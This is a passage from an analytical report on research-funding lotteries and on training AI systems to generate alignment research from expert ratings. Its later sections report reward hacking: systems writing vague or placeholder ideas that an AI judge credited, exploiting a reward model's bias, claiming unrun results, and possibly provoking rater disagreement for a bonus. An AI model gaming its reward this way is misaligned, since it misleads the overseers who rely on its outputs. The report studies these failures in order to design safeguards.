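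In its response to the evaluation, FWF said it would keep the program but remain flexible about when to use a draw, depending on the competition and the quality of the applications. It promised to set the criteria in advance and report on them afterward. FWF could isolate the effect of the draw by comparing the projects that won it with those the jury would have chosen next. Comparing calls with and without a draw would be less convincing, because the applications would differ too.

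### What Britain and New Zealand can show

The British Academy has allocated its small grants by lottery since 2022 and has extended the trial to 2028. Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100 in the latest. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programs and found that the scheme gained about 500 applicants a year.

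The mix of applicants also changed. Before the lottery, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13 percent of applications and won 11 percent of awards. Afterward, they submitted 19 percent and won 17 percent. The gap stayed at 2 percentage points, so the awards became more diverse because the applications did, not because these researchers did better once they applied. Any remaining gap must come from the quality screening or from chance, since every application in the draw is equally likely to win.

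Thomas and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of applicants could broaden the "diversity of ideas," but they studied the applicants, not their proposals. Researchers from a wider range of backgrounds may bring different ideas, but they may also propose safe projects if they expect the screening to reward such projects.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some grants since 2013. Because chance decides who wins, researchers can compare winners with losers without worrying that the winners were better to begin with. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5 percent fewer papers than losers and received 6 percent more citations. The margins of error were wide, from 33 percent fewer papers to 39 percent more, and from 21 percent fewer citations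 to 43 percent more.

This comparison tests whether funding helps the people who get it. Everyone in it had passed the same screening and entered the same draw, so it can't show whether a panel would have chosen better or more novel projects. Papers and citations also don't measure novelty.

Lotteries could still provide the random selection needed to test whether disagreement among reviewers predicts breakthroughs, as long as funders keep the reviewers' scores and set the entry threshold low enough to include some proposals that only a minority of reviewers liked.

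### Fairness and effort

Many funders adopt lotteries mainly for fairness rather than to support novelty, according to earlier research cited in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023). A draw can't favor a famous university or a fashionable method. Funders also hope to spend less time in panel meetings and make less cautious choices.

Supporters also argue that applying for grants wastes a lot of researchers' time. A lottery could reduce the waste, since there is little point in polishing a proposal that is already good enough to enter the draw. So far, applicants don't seem to have responded this way. Only 5 percent of 1000 Ideas awardees and about 10 percent of unsuccessful applicants said that knowing about the draw had affected how long they spent applying. In a New Zealand survey that Vingre and colleagues cite, 75 percent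 of respondents said the lottery hadn't changed the time they spent, and 69 percent said the same of their approach.

A lottery can even increase total effort by attracting more applicants. With 1,100 applications instead of 600, the British Academy's applicants would spend more time overall unless each application took at least 45 percent less time. People who lose a draw may save time when they reapply, because losing doesn't mean their proposal was flawed. Of 42 people who applied to 1000 Ideas again after losing the draw, 17 made only superficial changes or none.

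Critics of funding lotteries worry about project quality and applicant morale. About half of the applicants to 1000 Ideas, including 46 percent of the winners, thought a draw increased the risk of selecting low-quality projects. Still, 81 percent of winners and 57 percent of unsuccessful applicants found the draw acceptable for this program. At Leeds, three of the 12 applicants who answered a questionnaire said the draw had put them off. One was frustrated that a proposal with a lower score could win ahead of theirs.

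Golberg (2022), in *Adam Golberg has a (partial) list of questions*, broadly welcomes the experiments with funding lotteries but suspects that an open lottery is more demoralizing than a process that only feels like one. Golberg also asks whether a university would treat two researchers equally for promotion if both passed the screening but only one won the draw.

Reviewers may respond to a lottery too. One Leeds reviewer realized that letting more proposals into the draw would reduce each one's chance, but said this hadn't affected their decisions. If other reviewers became stricter to protect their favorites' chances, they would raise the threshold for entering the draw, which in the earlier example hurts unfamiliar proposals most.

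### How long would a proper trial take?

A funder could randomly assign proposals to either a lottery or a committee and compare the projects that each one selects. The number of funded projects needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

Here d is the difference the funder wants to detect, in standard deviations. With the other two numbers, the funder has a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a UK health funder looking for a difference of 0.4 in the benefit to patients. It would need 132 funded projects in each group, or 264 in total, which means 1,320 applications if one in five succeeds. At 180 suitable applications a year, it would take 7.3 years to award the grants and about another ten to see the benefits.

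A trial of novelty might have to be larger. In the medical school competition, a proposal's rank fell by about 4.5 percentile points for each standard deviation of novelty. If a committee had the same bias and funded one proposal in five, its choices would be about 0.22 standard deviations less novel than a lottery's. Detecting that difference would take about 880 funded projects, or nearly 25 years at the same rate. The funder could measure novelty from the proposals, without waiting for the projects' results.

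Stafford and colleagues also describe a cheaper method, called a shadow experiment. The funder makes its decisions as usual, then checks whether the proposals its committee chose were less novel than the average for all fundable proposals, which a lottery would match on average. Detecting a difference of 0.22 would take about 220 funded projects, and the funder could use records from past competitions.

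A shadow experiment can't show whether a lottery would attract bolder applicants or lead to more discoveries. To compare real trials, funders also need to measure the same outcomes in each. In *Randomisation in funding allocation*, Stafford (October 2025) presented work on a standard set of outcomes for such trials, including "project innovation / conservatism".

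## What happens when average ratings train an AI system to do alignment research?

A funder that averages ratings chooses among proposals people have already written, and some people keep writing unusual ones. An AI system trained on average ratings learns to write whatever scores well, so even a small penalty on one kind of idea could make it almost stop proposing that kind. Nobody has shown this happening in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The reasons to expect it come from the mathematics of training and from systems that generate research ideas in other fields.

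### From ratings to training

The AI system first writes some proposals, and experts score them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the experts' scores from the text. The system then writes many more proposals, which the reward model scores because experts are slow. Training makes the system more likely to write proposals like the ones that scored highest. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had each rater score 2,000 research ideas once, then trained a system to write ideas that rater would score highly, without collecting any more ratings.

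Research on making AI more capable often doesn't need ratings, because researchers can measure the result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of that technique's improvement. An unusual idea that raised the score would have received full credit, even if experts had rated it poorly.

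Some alignment research works this way too. A researcher can plant a flaw in a model and count how often a new monitoring method catches it. But nobody can yet measure whether the method will still work on future systems that are more capable and may recognize when someone is testing them, so people have to rely on judgment.

The experts who would rate alignment research disagree about the basics. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that most alignment work was not addressing the problems that matter, and that people couldn't safely rely on checking a very capable AI's plans. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human preferences, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that research is much easier to check than to produce in almost every field. If Yudkowsky is right, expert ratings are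 a poor training reward no matter how they are combined.

### How the reward model loses the spread

Suppose several experts score a proposal and the reward model has to predict their scores with a single number, r. A common way to train it is to minimize the average squared error, which splits into two parts:

average of (xᵢ − r)² = (x̄ − r)² + s²

The model can reduce the first part to zero by predicting the mean, x̄, but it can't reduce the second part, the variance, because r doesn't appear in it. Suppose one proposal has scores of 7, 7 and 7 and another has scores of 9, 7 and 5. The model predicts 7 for both, and the disagreement over the second proposal shows up only as an error that training can't remove.

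A model trained to predict expert ratings learns to average them, even if each proposal has only one rater and nobody calculates an average. If half the experts give similar proposals a 9 and the other half give them a 5, and the model isn't told who gave which score, its best prediction is 7.

The reward model also removes the chance variation that sometimes helps divisive proposals. The earlier proposal that split its field between 9s and 5s sometimes passed a random panel of five, but a reward model trained on enough ratings would score it 7.0 every time.

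### How training magnifies a small gap

Developers usually want the system to earn high rewards without drifting too far from how it wrote before training. A standard method maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of that drift, so a small β lets the reward dominate. The solution is:

new frequency ∝ starting frequency × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to." If conventional proposals earn 0.2 points more than unconventional ones, training multiplies the odds that the system produces a conventional proposal by exp(0.2/β).

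| β | Odds are multiplied by | Unconventional share, starting from 50% | Unconventional share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 45% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

The same gap would affect a funder's decisions much less. In the earlier competition, 9 percent of ordinary proposals passed. If unconventional proposals were equally good and equally hard to judge, but reviewers marked them down by 0.2, about 6 percent of them would still pass.

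Training on the mean rating could also favor compromises that nobody thinks are excellent. Suppose half the experts in a field prefer theory and half prefer experiments. Each side gives its own kind of proposal a 9 and the other kind a 3, so both kinds average 6. A proposal that mixes the two gets a 6.5 from everyone. If all three kinds start out equally common and β is 0.1, the mixed kind makes up about 99 percent of the trained system's proposals.

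Once the system stops proposing a kind of idea, the loss may be hard to reverse. Experts have no new examples to rate, so the reward model never gets the data that could correct the low scores it gives such ideas.

However, the table assumes that all proposals of the same kind earn the same reward. If the rewards of unconventional proposals vary more, training can favor the best of them. With a β of 0.1 and rewards that follow bell curves with standard deviations of 0.2 for conventional proposals and 0.3 for unconventional ones, the unconventional proposals would gain slightly on the conventional ones despite their lower average. This requires the reward model to score better unconventional ideas higher. If its training data included few of them, it will tend to give them all similar scores, much as the cautious reviewer discounts a strong first impression.

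Recent systems also don't follow the formula exactly. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, used a β of 0.01 and rewards from 0 to 5. By the formula, a gap of 0.2 would multiply the odds by almost 500 million. But their system writes four ideas for the same research goal and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

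If three ideas tie and the fourth scores lower, the fourth has an advantage of −1.7 whether the gap is 0.01 points or 2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A trivial reduction in score can therefore affect training as much as a serious one. Usually the other ideas don't tie, and the larger differences between them outweigh a small reduction. Kale and colleagues' rewards also come in steps of 1.25, so many small gaps disappear.

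### Systems trained to propose research

Several teams have trained AI systems on signals of what the research community values. They worked mostly on computer science or on science in general, so their results apply to alignment research only by analogy.

*AlphaResearch* (2025) trained a reward model on ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2024 and used it to screen the ideas its system generated. The model sorted ideas from ICLR 2025 into good and bad with 72 percent accuracy, better than human annotators. But such a model can only be as good a guide as the reviews it learned from. Huang found that ICLR scores didn't predict which papers changed the direction of later research, although the measure of changed direction was unreliable.

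Other teams have used citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. For papers published after the training period, their larger judge picked the more cited one 83 percent of the time. It also did well at picking the paper with the higher ICLR score, so it may have learned what reviewers like as well as what gets cited.

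Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator wrote several ideas in response to the same paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. An idea that loses every comparison gets zero, whether it loses narrowly or badly. Other AI models preferred the trained generator's ideas to those of the untrained version about 80 percent of the time. Tong and colleagues leave better recognition of distinctive and diverse ideas to future work.

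Kale and colleagues sorted papers into five classes by citations per year, which loses information about both novel and contested research. The top class begins at 40 citations a year, so a paper that transforms its field counts the same as one that is merely popular. They counted citations in March 2026, when the newest papers, from December 2024, were just over a year old. Highly novel papers tend to be cited less than ordinary ones in their first three years, so the most recent ones may have been classed too low.

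The reward model estimates the chance that an idea belongs in each class, but the reward uses only one predicted class. An idea with a 60 percent chance of being in the middle class and a 40 percent chance of being in the top class would get 2.5 out of 5, the same as an idea certain to be in the middle class.

After training, a majority of three AI judges rated 52 percent of the system's ideas impactful, up from 31 percent before. But one judge approved 82 percent of the trained system's ideas and another only 20 percent. In one example that Kale and colleagues present as a success, the system wrote that its proposed method achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets," although nobody had run the experiment. Neither team carried out the ideas its system produced, so these results show that training can raise AI judges' ratings, but not that it leads to better research.

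A system can also learn to satisfy the reward model without satisfying the person whose ratings it was trained on. Gu and colleagues trained one system to please GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that served as one of their raters. A separate AI judge took off points for faults such as unsupported claims and ideas that repackaged earlier work. When they removed this judge but kept the reward for matching Terra's taste, Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem. A model trained only with rewards to forecast which ideas would succeed found ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly.

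Even a perfect reward model would be learning from raters whose standards change. Zhang and colleagues tuned a system to scientists' first round of ratings, and the apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for changes in the scientists' standards.

### Narrow ideas before any ratings

Training on ratings would also start with systems that already tend towards familiar ideas. When the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on its own work, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts in research tasks, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, an evaluation by Hong (2026). In an earlier round of tests, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). These tests didn't cover alignment research in particular, but if models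 rarely make unconventional proposals before this training, the last column of the table is the more realistic one.

Research agents can also get stuck when they have an objective score to improve. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of the same agent often settled on narrow sets of similar solutions, some much worse than others, and that more computing time didn't close the gap. The paper's method periodically splits the agent into several copies with the same files but no memory of the conversation, then continues from the best copy. Across 13 tasks, this improved the average score by 66 percent over a single run with the same amount of computing. But the method needs a score to identify the best copy, and in alignment research that score might come from the same reward model that undervalued the unusual idea.

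### AI reviewers and unusual work

Developers could replace the human experts with AI reviewers, which are much cheaper. The evidence on how AI reviewers rate unusual papers is mixed. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, compared nine openly available models with human reviewers. The models' scores correlated at best weakly with the human scores, at about 0.15 when the models were given only a paper's abstract. The models' scores were more closely related to later citations and to measures of novelty and conventionality. Even so, Akella and colleagues warn that the models are poorly suited to identifying truly disruptive and novel work.

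The models' average scores were between 7.6 and 9.0. Their typical error was one point or less for papers that humans rated 7 to 10, and 4.5 to 6.2 points for papers rated 3 or below. The smaller error on good papers doesn't show that the models judged them better, because giving almost every paper an 8 would also produce small errors on the best papers.

Newer models write better reviews but tend to notice the same things. When Kim and colleagues paired individual criticisms from two reviewers of the same paper, 21 percent of the pairs matched if both reviewers were AI models, compared with 3 percent if both were human. The AI reviewers could make only five criticisms each, which may have led them to pick the most obvious ones. Still, Kim and colleagues conclude that a panel of AI reviewers would probably reduce the diversity of perspectives. A funder or developer who wanted to use disagreement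 as a signal would then have less of it.

AI judgments of novelty can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to a test's setup can produce very different verdicts on the same idea.

Gu and colleagues' results suggest that AI raters have their own preferences. Two of the study's raters were PhD researchers and three were AI models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how often reward models trained on different people's ratings correctly predicted which of two ideas each researcher preferred. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

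| Whose preferences | Trained on their own ratings | Trained on the other researcher's ratings | Trained on Claude Haiku's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 77% | 75% | 54% |
| Second researcher | 80% | 75% | 46% |

Each researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences well, but the AI model's ratings were almost useless for predicting either researcher's preferences. By contrast, a reward model trained on the ratings of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash predicted Haiku's preferences 91 percent of the time. Part of this difference between people and AI models may arise because the reward models trained on AI ratings also received a review of the relevant literature.

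### Reward models that keep the disagreement

A reward model doesn't have to predict a single number. It can give a probability for every possible score, and its training can penalize it by:

loss = −log(probability it gave to the score the expert chose)

On average, this loss is lowest when the probabilities match the share of experts who would give each score. For the proposal with scores of 9, 7 and 5, the model would learn to assign each score a probability of one third.

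*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed models of this kind. It studied reward models that learn from choices between two answers instead of scores. If the people choosing have different values and the model can't tell those people apart, it ranks answers by how often they would beat a random alternative. This voting rule, called the Borda count, can favor an answer that most people find slightly better over one that a minority finds much better.

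The researchers tested their method on data in which some raters had judged answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. Because the model predicted a distribution of scores for each answer, they could choose answers by the low end of that distribution, which made harmful answers less likely to be chosen. A developer looking for bold research could use the same model to choose by the high end instead. If half the experts rate a proposal 9 and half rate it 5, the mean is 7, a low quantile is 5 and a high quantile is 9, and the developer has to decide which of these to reward.

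A predicted spread also mixes severity, taste and chance, just as a panel's variance does. Later methods address this by tracking who gave each rating. *PAL* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a blend of a few typical viewpoints. *Capturing individual human preferences with reward features* (Barreto and colleagues, 2025) learns features that everyone shares and a separate set of weights for each person. With enough ratings from each expert, such models could learn how severe each expert is and what each one values. They can't predict chance variation, so it stays in the error.

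Gu and colleagues go furthest and train a separate reward model for each person. The evidence that this produces ideas people prefer is weak so far. Of the two PhD researchers, one chose their own system's idea over one from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17, which could easily be luck. The method also takes a lot of each person's time. An alignment researcher who spent two minutes on each of 2,000 ideas would need more than 65 hours.

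### How one AI safety funder combines judgments

Separate reward models don't help if the developer averages their scores. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety and other work on threats to humanity's survival, combines judgments in a way that keeps more of the disagreement. This is a rare example from the alignment field, although the applicants are people and organizations, not AI systems.

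The fund asks several recommenders to assess the applicants. Each estimates how valuable the next dollar to each applicant would be, given how much money that applicant already has. The first $50,000 might be very valuable because it pays for a researcher, and the next $50,000 much less so. The recommenders discuss their estimates and can change them. A program then gives each recommender a share of a simulated budget and has them take turns granting small amounts, each time to the applicant for whom they rated the next dollar most valuable. The donors decide how much weight to give each recommender and can adjust the final grants.

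Suppose three recommenders control $100,000 each. Two think an unusual project is worthless, and the third thinks it is the best use of the next $100,000. The third can give the project their whole share, whereas a fund that ranked projects by average value might give it nothing. As with a golden ticket, one supporter can be enough, but that supporter then has less money for other projects. There doesn't appear to be any public evidence on whether projects with a single strong supporter have done better than the rest.

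A developer could divide an AI system's work in a similar way, for example by giving each of ten experts their own reward model and a tenth of the computing budget. The system would then keep proposing ideas that only one expert liked, so a minority view would get a limited share of the work instead of almost none.

### The case for trusting the average

The best argument for averaging is that most unconventional ideas are bad, and an AI system can produce them in huge numbers. If one approval is enough, and each of 20 experts independently approves 1 percent of bad safety ideas by mistake, a system that generates 1,000 bad ideas would get about 180 approved. Training would make this worse if the reward were the highest score any expert gives, because the system could learn which expert is easiest to convince.

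A bad safety idea can also do more harm than an ordinary failed project. If a company wrongly believes that a new method reliably detects deception, it may release a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back. The critics who voted against the method would have been the last protection, but their votes don't count under a rule that needs only one supporter.

But most of this danger comes from relying on an idea rather than testing it. A company could let one expert approve a small, contained experiment but require strong evidence and much broader agreement before using the result to protect a real system. A few experiments, such as those that deliberately train a model to be dangerous, would need a stricter rule from the start.

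Even if experts are right that unconventional ideas are worse on average, that doesn't justify almost eliminating them. As with Kitcher's chemists, a field can do better by putting some of its work into the less promising method. A system trained with a small β could put nearly all its effort into the better method because its ratings are slightly higher. A larger β would preserve more variety, but also more of the bad ideas that training was supposed to remove.

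## What if an AI system learns to provoke disagreement?

A developer who wants an AI system to keep proposing contested ideas could add a disagreement bonus to its reward. The danger is controversy-seeking, which means producing work that divides raters because disagreement itself is rewarded. The system wouldn't need to intend this, because training strengthens whatever habits score well. A proposal that half the experts hate can score well if the formula counts their low scores in its favor.

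### When division pays

Suppose half the experts give a proposal a 9 and the other half give it a 1. The mean is 5, and every score is four points from the mean, so the standard deviation is 4. If the reward is the mean plus one standard deviation, the proposal gets 9, the same as a proposal that every expert gives the top score of 9. If the reward is the mean plus 0.1 times the variance, it gets 6.6.

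| Experts' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + standard deviation | Mean + 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 9 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 85% give 9, 15% give 1 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 8.6 |
| Half give 9, half give 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Everyone gives 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If the reward is the mean rating plus a full standard deviation, a proposal that 85 percent of experts rate 9 and the rest rate 1 scores higher than one they all rate 9. A system could therefore raise its reward by making sure that about one expert in seven hated each proposal. Adding a tenth of the variance, instead of the standard deviation, avoids this. Changing a small share of the 9s to 1s lowers the mean by 8 times that share and raises the variance by almost 64 times it, so it raises the reward only if the variance is multiplied by more than 8/64, or 0.125.

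But few proposals get a 9 from everyone. Even with the smaller bonus, the evenly split proposal, with a mean of 5, earns more than one that everyone rates a 6.

Training magnifies these differences. In the earlier example of a field divided between theory and experiments, everyone gave the mixed kind of proposal a 6.5, and training on the mean with β at 0.1 made that kind about 99 percent of the system's proposals. The two partisan kinds each got half 9s and half 3s, for a mean of 6 and a variance of 9. A variance multiplier of 0.1 therefore raises their reward from 6 to 6.9, and the mixed kind falls to less than 1 percent. All three kinds stay equally common only if the multiplier is about 0.056, and a field divided differently would need a different value.

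### Dividing experts without a better idea

Vague writing may be the easiest way to divide experts. When a proposal leaves out details, some experts will imagine a good method, and others will see only that the details are missing. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on combining human feedback to train AI systems, lists ambiguous wording and differences in values as sources of disagreement that aren't simply error.

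A system could also take sides in a known dispute. An article in Research Professional News describes a hypothetical committee balanced between two schools of thought, each of which marks down the other's proposals, and suggests that funders treat the split as a disagreement worth resolving. Such a split is a good reason to fund an experiment that would settle the dispute. But a bonus for disagreement rewards the split itself, and a proposal that just repeats one school's position may divide the committee more than the decisive experiment would. The decisive experiment in Gross and Bergstrom's example about life on Mars would earn no bonus, because both sides rejected it.

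An AI system could also provoke disagreement by making bold claims that nobody can check. For example, a proposal might promise a method for detecting deception in AI systems that don't exist yet. Experts who like the argument may give it a 9 and those who want evidence may give it a 2, and no experiment available today could show who is right.

Confusing writing might have a similar effect, though the evidence is weak. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read AI responses before choosing between them, and found that disagreement was more common when their reading paths were longer and looped back. The choice itself may have been difficult, which would explain both the reading paths and the disagreement.

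### People learn this too

Human applicants can do all of this, and people who produce other kinds of work have changed it to suit a formula. In 2018, Facebook began to rank posts by how much interaction they caused. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that its internal point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment. The company wanted to encourage meaningful conversation, but an angry comment could count as much as a friendly one. One political party in Poland estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried to attack their opponents less harshly, but used what worked.

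An AI system in training would probably find such tricks more reliably than a human applicant. An applicant may write a few proposals a year, wait months for each decision and worry about their reputation. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 uses a score-raising trick by chance. Someone who writes 90 proposals in a career has about a 9 percent chance of finding it. A training run that produces 100,000 proposals will include about 100 examples, and each one makes the trick more likely next time. If every round of training doubled the trick's odds, about half of proposals would use it after ten rounds.

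### What social media rankings rewarded

Social media is the best-studied case of a ranking formula that counts an objection as a sign of interest. It is only an analogy, though, because platforms predict individual users' reactions and don't calculate how much a panel of experts disagrees.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. It compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each user with the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

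In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) in November 2024, each controlled by an AI model playing a fixed character. X's algorithmic feed again showed more toxic and polarizing posts than the chronological feed. The accounts could like posts, follow people and read replies, but they never posted anything, so the algorithm can't have chosen those posts because the accounts argued back.

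Among real users, replies seem to strongly influence what X's algorithm amplifies. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users and found that the algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with their stated values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies were only 6.8 percent of the users' interactions, but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest source of posts that conflicted with users' values. He said that giving predicted replies 15 times the weight when the post came from a friend had cut the problem by an order of magnitude, which suggests that the problem depended heavily on the details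 of the formula.

Some platforms have tried the opposite of rewarding disagreement. *Bridging Systems* (2023) describes rankings that favor posts liked by people on both sides and put the most divisive posts last. Twitter used a similar rule for notes that users wrote to correct misleading tweets (*Birdwatch*, 2022). A research funder could remove the incentive to provoke this way, but contested ideas would then do even worse than they do when ratings are averaged.

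An AI system could also learn to provoke disagreement without a bonus for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write campaign messages, using the messages that a majority of 20 simulated voters preferred. The trained models won 52 to 55 percent of simulated votes against their untrained versions. Their use of populist rhetoric also rose, from about 27 to 30 percent of messages for one model and from about 23 to 25 percent for the other. A majority vote gives no bonus for division, but it ignores how strongly the losing side objects, so a message can infuriate a minority and still win.

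### How training exploits a reward

Experiments in which an AI system learns from an imperfect judge offer a closer parallel. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The system being trained exploited this so persistently that the training collapsed.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how such errors grow during training. A model was trained to answer medical and science questions, while an AI checker decided which items on a checklist each answer satisfied. Every 25 training steps, three stronger AI models reviewed the items the checker had newly credited. With a weak checker, the share of these items that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent for medicine and from 63 to 75 percent for science.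 With a strong checker, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. In about a third of the errors, the checker gave credit for something the answer had left out, and a vague proposal could benefit from the same kind of error.

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, saw this happen with research ideas. Their system was given a research question from an accepted conference paper, and an AI judge rewarded it if its idea matched the paper's. The system learned to write ideas that were overlong, vague, or specific but irrelevant. Sometimes it wrote only a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea itself, decided that it matched and gave full reward.

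This is direct evidence that a system can learn to earn credit for an idea it hasn't had. But the judge gave only a yes or no, and the reward didn't depend on how much experts disagreed, so this wasn't a test of a disagreement bonus.

A bonus for predicted disagreement could also reward an AI system for writing proposals that the reward model can't score reliably. For a strange proposal, the reward model may predict every score from 1 to 9 with equal probability. The predicted mean is then 5 and the standard deviation about 2.6, so a reward equal to the mean plus one standard deviation would be 7.6, even if every real expert would give the proposal a 1.

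Researchers have seen something similar in AI agents that explore simulated worlds. Some earn rewards for reaching places where their predictions fail, to encourage curiosity. But a television that changes channels at random is never predictable, so the agent may keep watching it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a virtual maze and confirmed that randomness could be a problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) placed an agent on a grid with a predictable region and a random one. The agent made 11 percent of its early visits to the predictable region, and almost none by step 15,000.

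### Comparing the safeguards

Developers could get some of the benefit of disagreement without paying for it so directly. Each safeguard blocks some tricks and leaves others.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What a system could still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Count only high scores that come with written reasons | Earning reward from low scores | Experts who are easy to persuade |
| Give each expert a few champion votes and check their record later | Careless enthusiasm | A champion's known tastes, until results arrive |
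| Require a soundness check before counting any ratings | Vague, confusing or unsupported proposals | Gaps in the check, and well-written partisanship |
| Use disagreement to choose what gets a cheap test, and keep it out of the reward | Direct payment for division | Misleading test results, if those affect the reward |
| Reserve part of the portfolio for contested ideas | Provocation taking over all the work | Competition to be the most divisive within that part |
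| Draw lots among contested ideas that pass a check | Any gain from dividing experts more than necessary | Large numbers of near-copies |

Written reasons help only if someone judges them. Otherwise, a system could put praise in its proposals for raters to repeat. *DeepInnovator* (2026) addresses a related problem by separating advice from reward. One model suggests how to improve an idea, and another, which doesn't use those comments, decides whether the new version is better, so the system isn't rewarded for repeating their wording. A developer could similarly have a second group of experts judge a supporter's reasons without seeing the supporter's score.

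Champion votes are no longer scarce if a reward model predicts them, because it can predict votes for any number of proposals. The developer would have to ration the predictions too, for example by rewarding only the top 1 percent of predictions for each expert. Checking champions' records is slow. If one champion's choices succeed 20 percent of the time and another's 10 percent, it takes about 200 choices from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Champions could also protect their records by choosing safe proposals, so the developer should compare their choices with other proposals that had the same average score.

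**A soundness check** is the most direct protection against bad writing and empty claims. Gu and colleagues subtract up to one point from a proposal's score for each of five faults, including presenting expected results as established ones. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, so that persuasive wording alone can't raise the score. An AI judge preferred the full system to a version without this rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance. A proposal with a serious fault can still score well if it strongly appeals to the rater. Requiring proposals to pass the check before counting any ratings would prevent that.

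The check can be too weak or too strict. Even with the strong checker, Mahmoud and colleagues found that AI judges using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. Salimi and colleagues eventually built a judge that approved no bad ideas in a test set of 177, but it approved only 30 percent of the good ones. It therefore approved at most about 53 ideas in one pass through the set, so an error rate of up to about 5 percent could have gone unnoticed, and training would push the system toward those errors. A check that strict might also reject most unconventional ideas. The check should be based on whether the method could answer the question, not on whether the expected answer is likely.

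A soundness check won't catch a clear, competent proposal that merely takes sides. To detect these proposals, a developer could adapt Birdwatch's algorithm, which uses people's ratings to estimate where they stand between opposing camps. A split that follows the experts' usual camps provides little new information about the proposal, but an unexpected split may be more interesting.

Cheap tests can show whether a disagreement was about anything real. The early fix for curious agents was to reward only prediction errors that shrink with learning, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). A developer could likewise ask experts to rescore a proposal after a small experiment to see whether they now agree. But agreement may also increase because the experimenters filled in details that a vague proposal left out, so the proposal should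 state in advance what each result would mean. Chance changes in scores can also look like progress. In *Curiosity-Critic*, an agent rewarded for improvement still made only 32 percent of its late visits to the predictable region.

Keeping disagreement out of the reward also leaves the original problem unsolved, because a system still trained on the mean rating may stop writing contested proposals for the developer to test. The developer could take proposals from an earlier version of the system, or from one trained with a larger β.

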